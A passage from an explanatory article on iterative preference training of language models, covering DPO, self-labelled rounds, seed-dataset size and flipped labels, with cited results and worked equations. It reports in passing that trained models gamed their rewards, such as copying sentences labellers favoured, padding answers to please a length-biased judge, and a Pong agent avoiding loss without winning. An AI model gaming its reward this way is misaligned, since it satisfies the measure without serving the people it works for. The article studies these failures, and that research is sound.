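# How the first preference dataset shapes later rounds of language-model alignment

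## How a language model is aligned in rounds from a first set of preferences

Developers train a large language model in stages. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers then teaches it to respond to requests. Preference training adjusts the resulting SFT model using judgements about which of two responses is better. It is a standard way to align a model, which means bringing its behaviour closer to what people want.

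Good preference judgements are expensive, so many methods collect one set at the outset and then train the model in rounds. In each round, the model writes new responses, a labeller ranks them, and the model trains again on the rankings. The initial set is called the seed data. It may be small, biased or full of mistakes, and anyone who plans several rounds needs to know whether the later ones correct these faults or compound them.

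### Preference pairs, rewards and DPO

The basic unit of data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a dispreferred response $y_l$. Labellers compare responses because scoring them one at a time works badly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores in synthetic tests.

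To learn from pairs one needs a link between comparisons and quality. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden numerical score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where the logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, the labeller picks the better one with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 73%. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same 73%, since only the difference counts. Some disagreement is thus part of the model from the start: on this pair, 27% of perfectly honest labels go to the worse response.

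An explicit reward model is a separate network that outputs such a score. Developers often start it from the SFT model, add a layer that produces a single number, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

over the preference pairs. With scores of 2 and 1 in the right order, a pair adds about 0.31 to the loss. If someone had recorded the label backwards, the same scores would add 1.31, and training would push them towards the wrong order.

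The reward model then steers the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy: $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability it gives to response $y$ for prompt $x$. Chasing reward alone can drive a policy into strange text that happens to score well. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right).$$

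The KL divergence measures how far the two distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalised. Learning a reward from people's preferences and then optimising it by reinforcement learning is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that one can skip the reinforcement learning. The objective above has an exact solution,

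$$\pi(y \mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose only two responses are possible: a poor one with reward 0, which the reference policy gives 80% of the time, and a good one with reward 1, which it gives 20% of the time. With $\beta=0.5$ the best policy gives the good response 65% of the time. The reference probability enters as a multiplier, so a response that the reference policy practically never gives stays rare unless its reward is enormous.

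Turning the solution around gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. Computing $Z(x)$ means summing over every possible response, which is hopeless for real text. But $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley–Terry subtracts one response's reward from the other's, so it cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

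$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The policy now trains directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Its implicit reward is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. In the two-response example, this is $0.5\log(0.65/0.20)\approx 0.59$ for the good response and $0.5\log(0.35/0.80)\approx -0.41$ for the poor one. The gap is 1.00, the same as the gap in true reward. A DPO-trained policy can therefore also score responses, including ones that no person has labelled.

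### What happens in a round

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use that scorer to produce new training data. They begin with a policy that has already had DPO on seed data. Each round then runs as follows:

1. For each prompt, the current policy writes several responses. Because they come from the policy now in training, they are on-policy.
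2. The implicit reward, less a deduction for length, gives each response a score. The highest scorer becomes the preferred response and the lowest the dispreferred one.
3. The new pairs go into a mixture with pairs from the seed data, and the policy trains on the mixture with DPO.
4. The trained policy replaces the old one, and the next round begins.

The labels in step 2 are pseudo-labels, meaning that a model assigned them and training treats them like any other preference. The round is self-labelled because nobody outside the loop provides labels for it. A round whose labels come from an explicit reward model trained on the seed data is also self-labelled.

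A round is freshly labelled if the labels in step 2 come from people or from a judge that was not trained on the seed data. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used this method in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Roughly every week, they had crowdworkers compare responses from their newest policies, added these comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and policies. To check that the gain did not come simply from having more data, they trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the original dataset and another on the same number, one-third of them from the original dataset and the rest from improved models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixed data.

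The field's terminology blurs this distinction. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, uses "iterative (online) DPO" for a model that grades its own responses, whereas *RLHF Workflow* (2024) describes online iterative RLHF as querying a preference source about every new pair. The difference greatly affects how much influence the seed data has. A self-labelled round adds no new information about what people want, so if the seed data produced a labeller that favours flattery, the next ten thousand labels will favour it too. Fresh labels can contradict the seed data, at least on the responses the policy writes.

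### How seed data reaches later rounds

That last condition points to the starting policy, one of three routes by which the first dataset affects later rounds. The first training run shapes which responses the policy tends to write, and labellers cannot prefer a response that never appears. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) notes that online preference methods in general improve the choice among candidates a model produces, but cannot by themselves elicit good behaviour that the model rarely shows. Fresh labels therefore do not remove this influence, even if the labellers are perfect.

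The first dataset also influences later rounds through the labeller, which picks the winning response. In self-labelled rounds, the labeller is derived from the seed data, whether it is an explicit reward model or an implicit reward. Fresh labels greatly weaken this influence but don't quite remove it, because the reward model that guides the policy between batches of labels usually still learns from the old labels.

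Developers also mix seed pairs back into training, as in step 3 above. Chen and colleagues do this so that the policy doesn't forget what it learned in its first DPO run. They regard the seed pairs as well labelled but off-policy, and the new pairs as closer to on-policy but noisily labelled, so each makes up for a weakness of the other. *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025) reports a similar trade-off and also keeps older data for its diversity. Ziegler and colleagues went further and reinitialized the reward model at every retraining, then trained it for one pass over all the labels collected so far. Reusing seed labels steadies the later rounds if the labels are sound, but otherwise reinforces the same mistakes in each round.

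### What can be wrong with seed data

Random label errors are the simplest fault, such as when a tired labeller clicks the wrong button or misreads a response. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, accounted for such errors by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, however obvious the comparison. Experimenters simulate them by reversing a chosen share of the labels, called the flip rate $\varepsilon$. Because these errors don't consistently favour one kind of response, collecting more labels tends to reduce their effect.

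Contradictory labels are not necessarily errors, however. When Ziegler and colleagues themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines 10,461 comparisons that crowdworkers and screened experts each labelled twice. It finds large disagreement between the two groups on individual pairs, so treating one group's labels as noise means deciding whose preferences count.

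A systematic bias skews labels in the same direction every time, so more labels from the same people only entrench it. In their summarisation experiments, Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but gave no instruction about copying. After 60,000 labels, the model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Labellers preferred its output to human-written summaries in 96% and 84% of cases respectively, probably because copied sentences are quick to check. A preference for long responses is also a systematic bias.

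A preference dataset can have correct labels but poor responses. To explore how a model could go wrong, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers provoke it and choose the *more* harmful of two replies at each turn, so that conversations grew steadily worse. The data showed what to avoid, but beyond the first turn it contained little that resembled a thoughtful answer to a harmful request, and correctly labelling two bad replies doesn't provide an example of a good one. Many early policies fell back on stock responses, such as recommending therapy to any user who expressed displeasure. The researchers attributed this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, which their data collection method had made easy.

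A dataset can also have poor coverage, meaning that it poorly represents the responses a good policy would give. Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model for Pong only on comparisons from the beginning of training, before the agent could play. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and produced endless identical volleys. The labels came from the game's true score, so careless labeling cannot explain the failure. The early clips did not contain the kind of play that mattered later.

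### From retrained reward models to self-rewarding ones

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the line of work that includes the Pong agent to two independent papers from 2011. Christiano and colleagues extended the idea to deep neural networks. Unlike the Pong variant, their main system kept collecting comparisons and updating its reward model as the agent improved. Ziegler and colleagues applied this approach to language, retraining their reward model 19 times during training. On Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the resulting policy to one trained on 60,000 labels of only the original model's output, by 71% according to the paper's introduction and 64% according to its results. For continuing a story in a cheerful or vivid style, 5,000 labels of the original model's output worked just as well. How long a seed dataset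 remains sufficient evidently depends on the task.

Continuous labelling was troublesome to run, so the team recommended working in batches, with each round of labelling followed by training and then sampling from the new policy for the next round. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) followed much the same pattern. Its developers collected new human preferences on the latest model's outputs before each round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on outputs unlike those it was trained on.

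All of this needs people in every round, but Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, tried to use them only at the start. Their seed set, drawn from the public Open Assistant collection, held 3,200 example answers and 1,630 examples of judging, but no preference pairs for DPO. To make the judging examples, they had a fine-tuned Llama 2 70B assess responses that people had already ranked, and kept the assessments whose scores agreed with the human ranking. They then trained the model on both sets with supervised learning and ran two self-labelled rounds. In each round, the model wrote four responses to each prompt, scored each response out of five three times, and was trained with DPO on pairs of the best and worst responses. The first round used 3,964 pairs and the second 6,942.

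The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The researchers' larger hope was that a judge that improves along with the policy might end up better than any judge the seed data alone could have produced, although they expected the effect to level off. The results give this some support. Agreement with human rankings was 65.1% without the 1,630 judging examples in the seed data and 78.7% with them. It rose another 3.0 points, to 81.7%, after both self-labelled rounds, which used more than 10,000 pairs.

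The win rates should also be discounted somewhat, since the average response more than doubled in length and GPT-4 may have favored longer responses. The model also improved less in mathematics, code and reasoning. Yuan and colleagues suspect this is because few of the seed prompts, which served as examples for the new prompts, covered these areas.

Later tests have been less encouraging about the judge. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) includes a rerun of the method with a length control, in which the judge's agreement with people went from 63.0% after the first round to 64.1%, 60.2% and finally 61.5%. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a judge that starts out unreliable. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on its own verdicts about safety prompts, corrupted a share of those verdicts, and compared the results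 with a version in which the judge stayed frozen while the policy changed. Both versions shared the same first update. When the initial verdicts matched GPT-5's 72.1% of the time, answer quality fell after that update by a further 12.8 points by the third iteration if the judge changed with the policy, and by 0.1 if it did not. At 17.0% agreement, the further falls were 48.8 and 6.0 points. Most of the later damage therefore came from the judge getting worse as the model trained on its own bad labels. The experiment corrupted the model's verdicts, not the seed data, but seed data that produces a poor judge would presumably start the same decline.

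## How many labelled pairs are enough to start

A seed dataset can produce a poor judge just by being too small, so anyone starting from scratch needs to know roughly how few pairs are enough. In *Spread Preference Annotation*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) varied the seed data from about 500 pairs to about 6,000 and ran the same self-labelled rounds on each set. Their method, SPA, closely resembles the loop of Chen and colleagues, which appeared at about the same time.

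### How SPA spreads a few labels over many prompts

SPA first trains the SFT model on the seed pairs with ordinary DPO to produce an initial policy. Each round then uses a new batch of unlabelled prompts. The current policy generates two responses to each prompt, and SPA labels the one with the higher implicit reward, measured against the SFT model, as preferred.

Suppose the SFT model gives response A a log-probability of −120 and the policy gives it −110, while response B goes from −80 to −76. B is much more likely than A under both models. But training has raised A's log-probability by 10 and B's by only 4, so with $\beta=0.1$ their rewards are 1.0 and 0.4, and the predicted probability that A is preferred is about 65%. Comparing the policy with the SFT model removes much of the effect of factors unrelated to preference, such as a text's length.

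The policy then trains on the new pairs with DPO, this time using the version that generated them as the reference model. Unlike Chen and colleagues' loop, this method does not reuse the seed pairs, so the seed data can affect later rounds only through the starting policy and the labels that policy assigns.

Some of those labels will be wrong. SPA looks for the 10% of pairs on which the model in training is least confident and softens their labels, a technique known as label smoothing. With $p$ as the Bradley–Terry probability that the implicit rewards give, the loss for such a pair becomes

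$$-(1-\alpha)\log p(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)-\alpha\log p(y_l\succ y_w\mid x),\qquad \alpha=0.1.$$

In ordinary DPO, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens, but this SPA loss is lowest when the model is 90% confident in the label. A pair at 55% confidence still pushes the gap wider, but with just under 80% of the force it would have in ordinary DPO. SPA never reverses a label or discards a pair.

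A model that learned from its predecessor's labels is likely to share its predecessor's mistakes, which makes its own confidence a doubtful guide. Kim and colleagues therefore measure confidence with an imaginary policy that has moved further in the same direction. A language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). SPA extrapolates from the reference's logits through the current policy's:

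$$\tilde h=(1+\lambda)\,h_\theta-\lambda\,h_{\text{ref}},$$

with $\lambda$ at 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in successive rounds. If training has raised a token's logit by 2, the imaginary policy with $\lambda=1/2$ has it raised by 3. This approximates a policy trained under a weaker KL penalty, and it costs almost nothing because DPO computes both sets of logits anyway.

Kim and colleagues call this de-coupled noise detection, but the name overstates the separation. Both inputs come from the same line of models, and the method adds no outside information. If the extrapolation only multiplied every reward gap by 1.5, the same 10% of pairs would rank lowest. The selection changes only because rescaling the probabilities to sum to one at every token lowers a response's score wherever the policy has moved far from its reference.

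### What 2,000 pairs achieved

Kim and colleagues ran their main experiments on Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, after supervised fine-tuning on example conversations. The preference data came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of about 60,000 labelled pairs. They kept 2,000 of these (3.3%) as seed data and used only the prompts from the rest, in rounds of 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000.

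They evaluated the policies mainly on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own. The judge favours long answers, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) corrects for length with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts from the model's identity, the prompt's difficulty and the difference in length between the two answers. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how the model would do if its answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's.

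| Policy | Labelled pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0 | 7.58% | 4.72% | 901 |
| DPO on the seed data | 2,000 | 9.03% | 7.68% | 1,802 |
| SPA, one round | 2,000 | 11.88% | 12.95% | 2,150 |
| SPA, two rounds | 2,000 | 16.23% | 19.94% | 2,749 |
| SPA, three rounds | 2,000 | 15.39% | 21.13% | not reported |
| Zephyr | about 60,000 | 11.75% | 10.03% | 1,552 |

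Three self-labelled rounds raised the length-controlled win rate from 9.03% to 15.39%. Kim and colleagues also ran Zephyr, a published recipe, with DPO on all the labels, and it reached 11.75%.

SPA's lead over Zephyr reflects the limits of DPO on a fixed dataset at least as much as the strength of a small seed. Zephyr trained on a fixed set of responses that other models had written, while SPA trained on 58,000 pairs of on-policy responses. Without a loop, DPO scored 11.37% with 10% of the labels, and the other 90% added only 0.38 points. The comparison therefore doesn't show that 2,000 labels and a loop are better than 60,000 labels.

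The gains were also uneven. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, DPO on the seed data raised the score from 6.34 to 6.81, and three rounds of SPA then raised it only to 6.94. Coding hardly improved and mathematics got worse.

### Smaller and larger seeds

Kim and colleagues repeated the first two rounds with seeds of other sizes, keeping the unlabelled prompts the same.

| Share of labels (approximate pairs) | 0.8% (500) | 1.7% (1,000) | 3.3% (2,000) | 10% (6,000) |
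|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, length-controlled | 7.85% | 7.68% | 9.03% | 11.37% |
| SPA, length-controlled | 10.36% | 12.36% | 16.23% | 18.52% |
| DPO, raw | 5.53% | 5.49% | 7.68% | 9.32% |
| SPA, raw | 11.34% | 13.72% | 19.94% | 23.79% |

The self-labelled rounds helped at every dataset size, even where DPO alone barely changed the model's score. With 500 or 1,000 pairs, DPO left the policy within 0.3 points of the SFT model, but the self-labelled rounds then added 2.5 points with 500 pairs and 4.7 with 1,000. Apparently a policy can learn to tell better responses from worse ones before its own responses noticeably improve.

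But the loop did not make up for a smaller seed. Between 500 and 6,000 pairs, the DPO results differ by 3.5 points and the SPA results by 8.2. Training with the loop on 1,000 pairs gave better results than training without it on 6,000, and using the loop with 6,000 pairs did better still. These figures show no size beyond which more labels stop mattering. The curve looks steepest between 1,000 and 2,000 pairs, where the result rises by 3.9 points, but the 16.23% at 2,000 pairs comes from one random draw of pairs. The average over three draws is 15.46%, which reduces the rise to 3.1 points.

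Stronger starting models gained much less. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, reran SPA on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. With 611 UltraFeedback pairs, DPO alone reached 17.0% and SPA reached 18.2%. With 6,113 pairs, they reached 18.0% and 19.1%. SPA therefore added about one point at each size, and so did using ten times as many labels. Lee and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so their results call for some caution, but Kim and colleagues' own results on strong models look similar. SPA beat DPO by 0.9 points on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and by 1.1 on Phi-3-14B. The gain of six or seven points seems to be limited to models with little post-training beyond supervised fine-tuning.

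Other data can also substitute for preference pairs. Lee and colleagues' method reached 26.7% with the same 611 pairs by adding 20,786 ordinary example answers. It uses the pairs to find a reward threshold, then treats example answers above it as preferred and those below it as dispreferred.

### Starting with no pairs at all

Kim and colleagues also ran SPA without seed data, but on a different model, so the result can't be added to the table above as a row for zero pairs. They started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, which was already tuned to follow instructions, and used the base model before that tuning as the reference for labelling. The length-controlled win rate rose from 10.14% to 11.59% and the raw win rate from 6.31% to 9.79%.

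The labels in this run come from the difference between the two models. A base model might well continue a question with more questions, while the tuned model answers it, so an answer has a high log-ratio and wins the comparison. The algebra behind DPO allows the log-ratio of any two models to be treated as a reward. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) notes that every policy is optimal for the reward its log-ratio defines, so the policy need not have been trained on preferences. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) writes the log-ratio as a sum of per-token differences.

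So the run's first dataset was the examples that taught the model to follow instructions, and whoever chose them had already expressed a preference for that kind of response. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, cites the stronger claim that any model trained on next-token prediction contains a powerful general-purpose reward model. A gain of 1.45 points supports that claim only modestly.

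The log-ratio also picks up unintended differences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) applies the log-ratio to the Llama and Gemma base models, which differ in how they rank words for agency (roughly, achievement and power) and communion (roughly, care and connection). Reward models built on Llama and Gemma differ in the same way. A developer who starts without preference pairs therefore avoids the faults of a seed dataset but inherits those of earlier training.

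### Three draws of the same size

To see whether the choice of pairs mattered, Kim and colleagues drew 2,000 pairs three times and ran two rounds from each draw.

| Draw | DPO, length-controlled | SPA, length-controlled | DPO, raw | SPA, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.03% | 16.23% | 7.68% | 19.94% |
| B | 8.74% | 13.77% | 7.17% | 20.06% |
| C | 9.54% | 16.38% | 7.59% | 19.74% |

The length-controlled results are within 0.8 points of one another after DPO. After two self-labelled rounds they span 2.6 points, and their order is unchanged. We would expect this if the loop magnified small differences between seeds.

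Three draws are weak evidence, though. If SPA and DPO were equally variable and their scores normally distributed, SPA's variance would still exceed DPO's by this much about one time in fourteen with three results each. The same order would occur by chance one time in six. The raw win rates also did not spread out at all. Draw B has the lowest length-controlled score and the highest raw score, so its policy may simply have written longer answers.

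A standard 95% confidence interval for SPA's average runs from about 11.9% to 19.1%, so its lower end is roughly equal to the strongest baseline, 11.98%. Kim and colleagues report a lower end of 13.36%, above that baseline, but their figure is the average minus the variance. The improvement over DPO is better supported, since SPA gained at least five points from every draw.

### The third round and the length of answers

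With seed A, the length-controlled win rate fell from 16.23% after two rounds to 15.39% after three, although the third round was the largest. The raw win rate rose from 19.94% to 21.13%. When Kim and colleagues switched off the noise handling, the length-controlled rate also fell, from 15.08% to 14.41%, while the raw rate rose from 19.56% to 19.91%. They saw no improvement beyond the second round, and stopped after two rounds with Llama-3 and Phi-3 and after one with the smaller Phi-2.

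A fall of less than a point in the length-controlled win rate could be chance. For a win rate near 15% on 805 prompts, the standard error is about 1.3 points if each comparison counts as a win or a loss, though reusing the same prompts makes differences between policies somewhat more precise. Still, the raw rate rose while the length-controlled rate fell, as would happen if the policy kept writing longer answers without improving them. Average length had already tripled, from 901 characters in the SFT model to 2,749 after two rounds, compared with 2,049 for the baseline answers. The pattern is clearer with Llama-3, where SPA raised the raw win rate by 9.5 points over DPO but the length-controlled rate by only 0.9.

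The correction for length is imperfect. Dubois and colleagues found that one version of GPT-4 had a length-controlled win rate of 21.6% when asked for concise answers and 33.8% when asked for verbose ones. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports a range of 23% to 29% for a single model when only its target length changed. A possible cause, according to *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), is that the regression needs both short and long answers from a model to estimate the effect of length, and some models rarely write short ones. Some of SPA's six-point gain could therefore be due to length that the correction missed.

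Kim and colleagues subtracted a length penalty when assigning labels, much as Chen and colleagues do. After two rounds, the average answer was 2,448 characters with the penalty and 2,749 without it, but the length-controlled win rate was lower with the penalty, at 14.46% compared with 16.23%. If the extra text had been padding and the metric had corrected perfectly for length, the win rate should have stayed the same. Either the longer answers were better or the metric still favours longer answers.

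Kim and colleagues had also capped the training responses at 300 tokens, or roughly 900 characters, to limit length. The finished policies wrote answers about three times as long. Cutting off a response removes its ending, so the cap may have given the model fewer examples of when to stop, although they did not test this.

### Against a reward model with 500,000 pairs

PairRM is an explicit reward model trained on about 500,000 preference pairs, including UltraFeedback. When Kim and colleagues used it to label the responses in all three rounds, the policy reached 11.87%, well below SPA's 15.39%. The PairRM run had no noise handling, so the fair comparison is with SPA without noise handling, which scored 14.41%. Labelling with a version of the SFT model, fine-tuned on the seed pairs to act as a prompted judge, produced a lower score than either, at 9.28%.

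Kim and colleagues suggest that PairRM became less accurate as the policy's responses moved away from its training data, whereas SPA's labeller changes with the policy. This fits the results, since the two methods performed about equally after the first round and differed in the second. But starting the prompted judge from the latest policy, instead of keeping it fixed, raised its second-round result only from 9.49% to 9.74%, so keeping the labeller up to date cannot be the whole explanation.

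A narrower experiment helps here. Kim and colleagues took one policy after its first round and changed only the labeller for the second:

| Labeller for the second round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward, SFT model as reference | 15.08% | 19.56% |
| Implicit reward, previous policy as reference | 13.73% | 17.66% |
| PairRM | 13.57% | 13.72% |
| Policy's own likelihood, no reference | 12.83% | 12.35% |

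When both start from the same policy, SPA leads PairRM by 1.5 points after length correction, and the choice of reference accounts for nearly all of that lead. SPA's lead in raw win rate is much larger, which again suggests that its answers are longer. After three rounds, PairRM scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, with 6.98 against SPA's 6.94.

PairRM has also done well elsewhere. Two Mistral models trained with its labels score about 30% on Dubois and colleagues' leaderboard, one of them helped by picking the best of 16 answers. Because PairRM and SPA's labeller differ in both training data and form, the comparison cannot show whether an implicit reward beats an explicit one given equal data.

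### How much the noise handling added

Without any noise handling, three rounds of SPA gave 14.41%. Label smoothing raised this to 14.70%, and choosing the doubtful pairs with the extrapolated model raised it to 15.39%. The total gain of about one point comes from single runs and is smaller than the 1.4-point standard deviation produced by changing the seed pairs alone. On MT-Bench, smoothing without extrapolation scored best. A small effect is unsurprising, because the method shifts a tenth of the label weight on a tenth of the pairs, or 1% overall. Nearly all of SPA's improvement comes from generating and labelling new responses.

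Stronger corrections for bias may make a small set of labels more useful. In *ABC-Align* (2026), reward models trained with labels for 5% of the pairs reached 61.1% accuracy on the RewardBench test. Naively combining those labels with the remaining data raised accuracy to 64.8%, and controlling for bias raised it to 69.2%.

### Whose preferences the seed contains

GPT-4 produced the labels in Kim and colleagues' seed data, although they describe the data as human-annotated and the labels as gold. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025) explains that GPT-4 scored every response in UltraFeedback for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. *UltraFeedback* (2023) compares GPT-4's judgments with those of human raters on 400 pairs. GPT-4 agreed with individual raters 59.7% of the time and with the majority of three raters 68.6% of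 the time. Chance agreement would be 33%, because ties counted as a separate answer. The raters agreed with one another about as often as GPT-4 agreed with them.

GPT-4's labels are therefore no worse than one person's, but a GPT-4 model also judges the benchmark, which gives an advantage to a seed dataset that teaches GPT-4's preferences. Also, 2,000 labels from a single rater may well be more useful than 2,000 from a crowd whose members disagree, so the label counts in these experiments could be too low for a team that collects its labels from people.

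Kim and colleagues also sampled their small seed sets at random and left the labels unchanged, so they varied the quantity of labels but not their quality. SPA's noise handling would offer little protection against a faulty seed, because the first DPO run treats every seed label as correct. The noise handling applies only to labels that the policy assigns in later rounds.

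## What happens when labels in the starting data are flipped

Kim and colleagues varied the number of labels in the seed data, while *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) kept the number fixed and reversed some of the labels. Wrong labels are common in practice. *RE-PO* attributes them to annotator errors, inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise and careless or hostile feedback. *ROPO* (2024) cites many studies that found 20–40% of preferences to be incorrect or ambiguous, whether people or language models did the labelling.

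### Three rounds from a faulty seed

The experiment used Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, and single-turn conversations from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dataset, which Bai and colleagues collected. To measure quality, Zhang and colleagues trained a larger model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, on the preference pairs and treated its scores as the true, or "golden", reward.

They then trained an explicit reward model on the seed pairs, starting from the same SFT model as the policy, and kept it fixed afterwards. In each of three self-labelled rounds, the policy generated eight responses to each prompt in a fresh third of the prompts. The reward model picked the best and worst responses, and the policy was trained on those pairs with DPO. For comparison, offline DPO trained the policy directly on the seed pairs, without generating new responses.

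The table gives the gain in golden reward over the SFT model, with the win rate against the SFT model in brackets. The flip rate $\varepsilon$ is the chance that a seed label was reversed.

| Training | No added flips | $\varepsilon=0.3$ | $\varepsilon=0.45$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 1.22 (79%) | 0.66 (66%) | 0.14 (52%) |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 0.16 (53%) | 0.30 (53%) | −1.21 (24%) |
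| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 1.20 (78%) | 0.39 (58%) | −1.51 (19%) |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 1.71 (84%) | 0.82 (67%) | −1.50 (17%) |

Without added flips, three self-labelled rounds beat offline DPO by 0.49. With 30% of the labels flipped, both methods lost roughly half their gain, but the self-labelled policy still improved in every round and finished slightly ahead of offline DPO. With 45% flipped, offline DPO ended just above its starting point. The first self-labelled round left the policy far below that starting point, and the next two rounds did not bring it back up.

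Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs, random seeds or error bars, so each figure probably comes from a single training run. One run can reveal a large effect but cannot reliably rank two methods with similar results. In the table, the first round gained more with 30% of the labels flipped (0.30) than with none flipped (0.16). Flipping labels should not help, so this difference may be due to chance. If chance can produce a difference of 0.14, it can also produce the 0.16 by which three rounds of iterative DPO beat offline DPO at $\varepsilon=0.3$. The lead looks firmer in comparisons with the dataset's own preferred responses, where iterative DPO won 42% and offline DPO 32%.

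The fall at $\varepsilon=0.45$ is about ten times as large, so ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain it. But all three rounds used the same reward model, so they count as one observation of a collapse, not three. Flipping a different random set of labels might have led to a milder collapse.

### How much information the flips destroy

Suppose that a labeller would prefer response $y_1$ with probability $p$, and that someone then reverses each label with probability $\varepsilon$. The recorded label favours $y_1$ with probability

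$$\tilde p=(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \tilde p-\tfrac12=(1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

Flipping each label with probability $\varepsilon$ multiplies a response's margin over an even split by $1-2\varepsilon$. A response that would win 73% of the time, with a margin of 23 points, wins 59% of the recorded labels at $\varepsilon=0.3$ and 52% at $\varepsilon=0.45$.

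A smaller margin takes more labels to detect. For a fairly close comparison, the sampling error in the observed share of wins is about $1/(2\sqrt n)$ with $n$ labels. To detect the margin equally well, that error must shrink by the same factor as the margin, so $n$ must grow by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. This factor is 6.25 at $\varepsilon=0.3$ and 100 at $\varepsilon=0.45$. Ten thousand labels at the higher flip rate therefore detect the margin about as well as a hundred unflipped ones, and going from 0.3 to 0.45 cuts the effective size of the seed data sixteenfold.

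Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derived the same factor for a version of DPO that corrects for flips. They considered a simplified policy whose log-probabilities are linear in $d$ features, up to normalisation, and proved that the error in its learned parameters is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

The guarantee on the policy's reward also requires the SFT model's responses to cover the features well. Because it is an upper bound, it shows how many labels are enough, but not whether fewer would also be enough.

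The labels in Zhang and colleagues' experiment were also imperfect before any were flipped. They estimate that the Bradley–Terry model gives about 30% of labels to the worse response. Random flips correct some of these labels but make other labels wrong, so the labels agree with the golden ranking about 70% of the time with no added flips, 58% at $\varepsilon=0.3$ and 52% at $\varepsilon=0.45$. These percentages are approximate because the paper's main text describes the golden reward as labelling the training pairs, while its appendix reserves it for evaluation. Since *ROPO*'s range of 20–40% includes ambiguous preferences, the condition without added flips is probably the closest to an ordinary dataset. The labels at $\varepsilon=0.3$ are slightly worse than that range, and those at $\varepsilon=0.45$ have almost no signal left.

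### Why the policy can fall below its starting point

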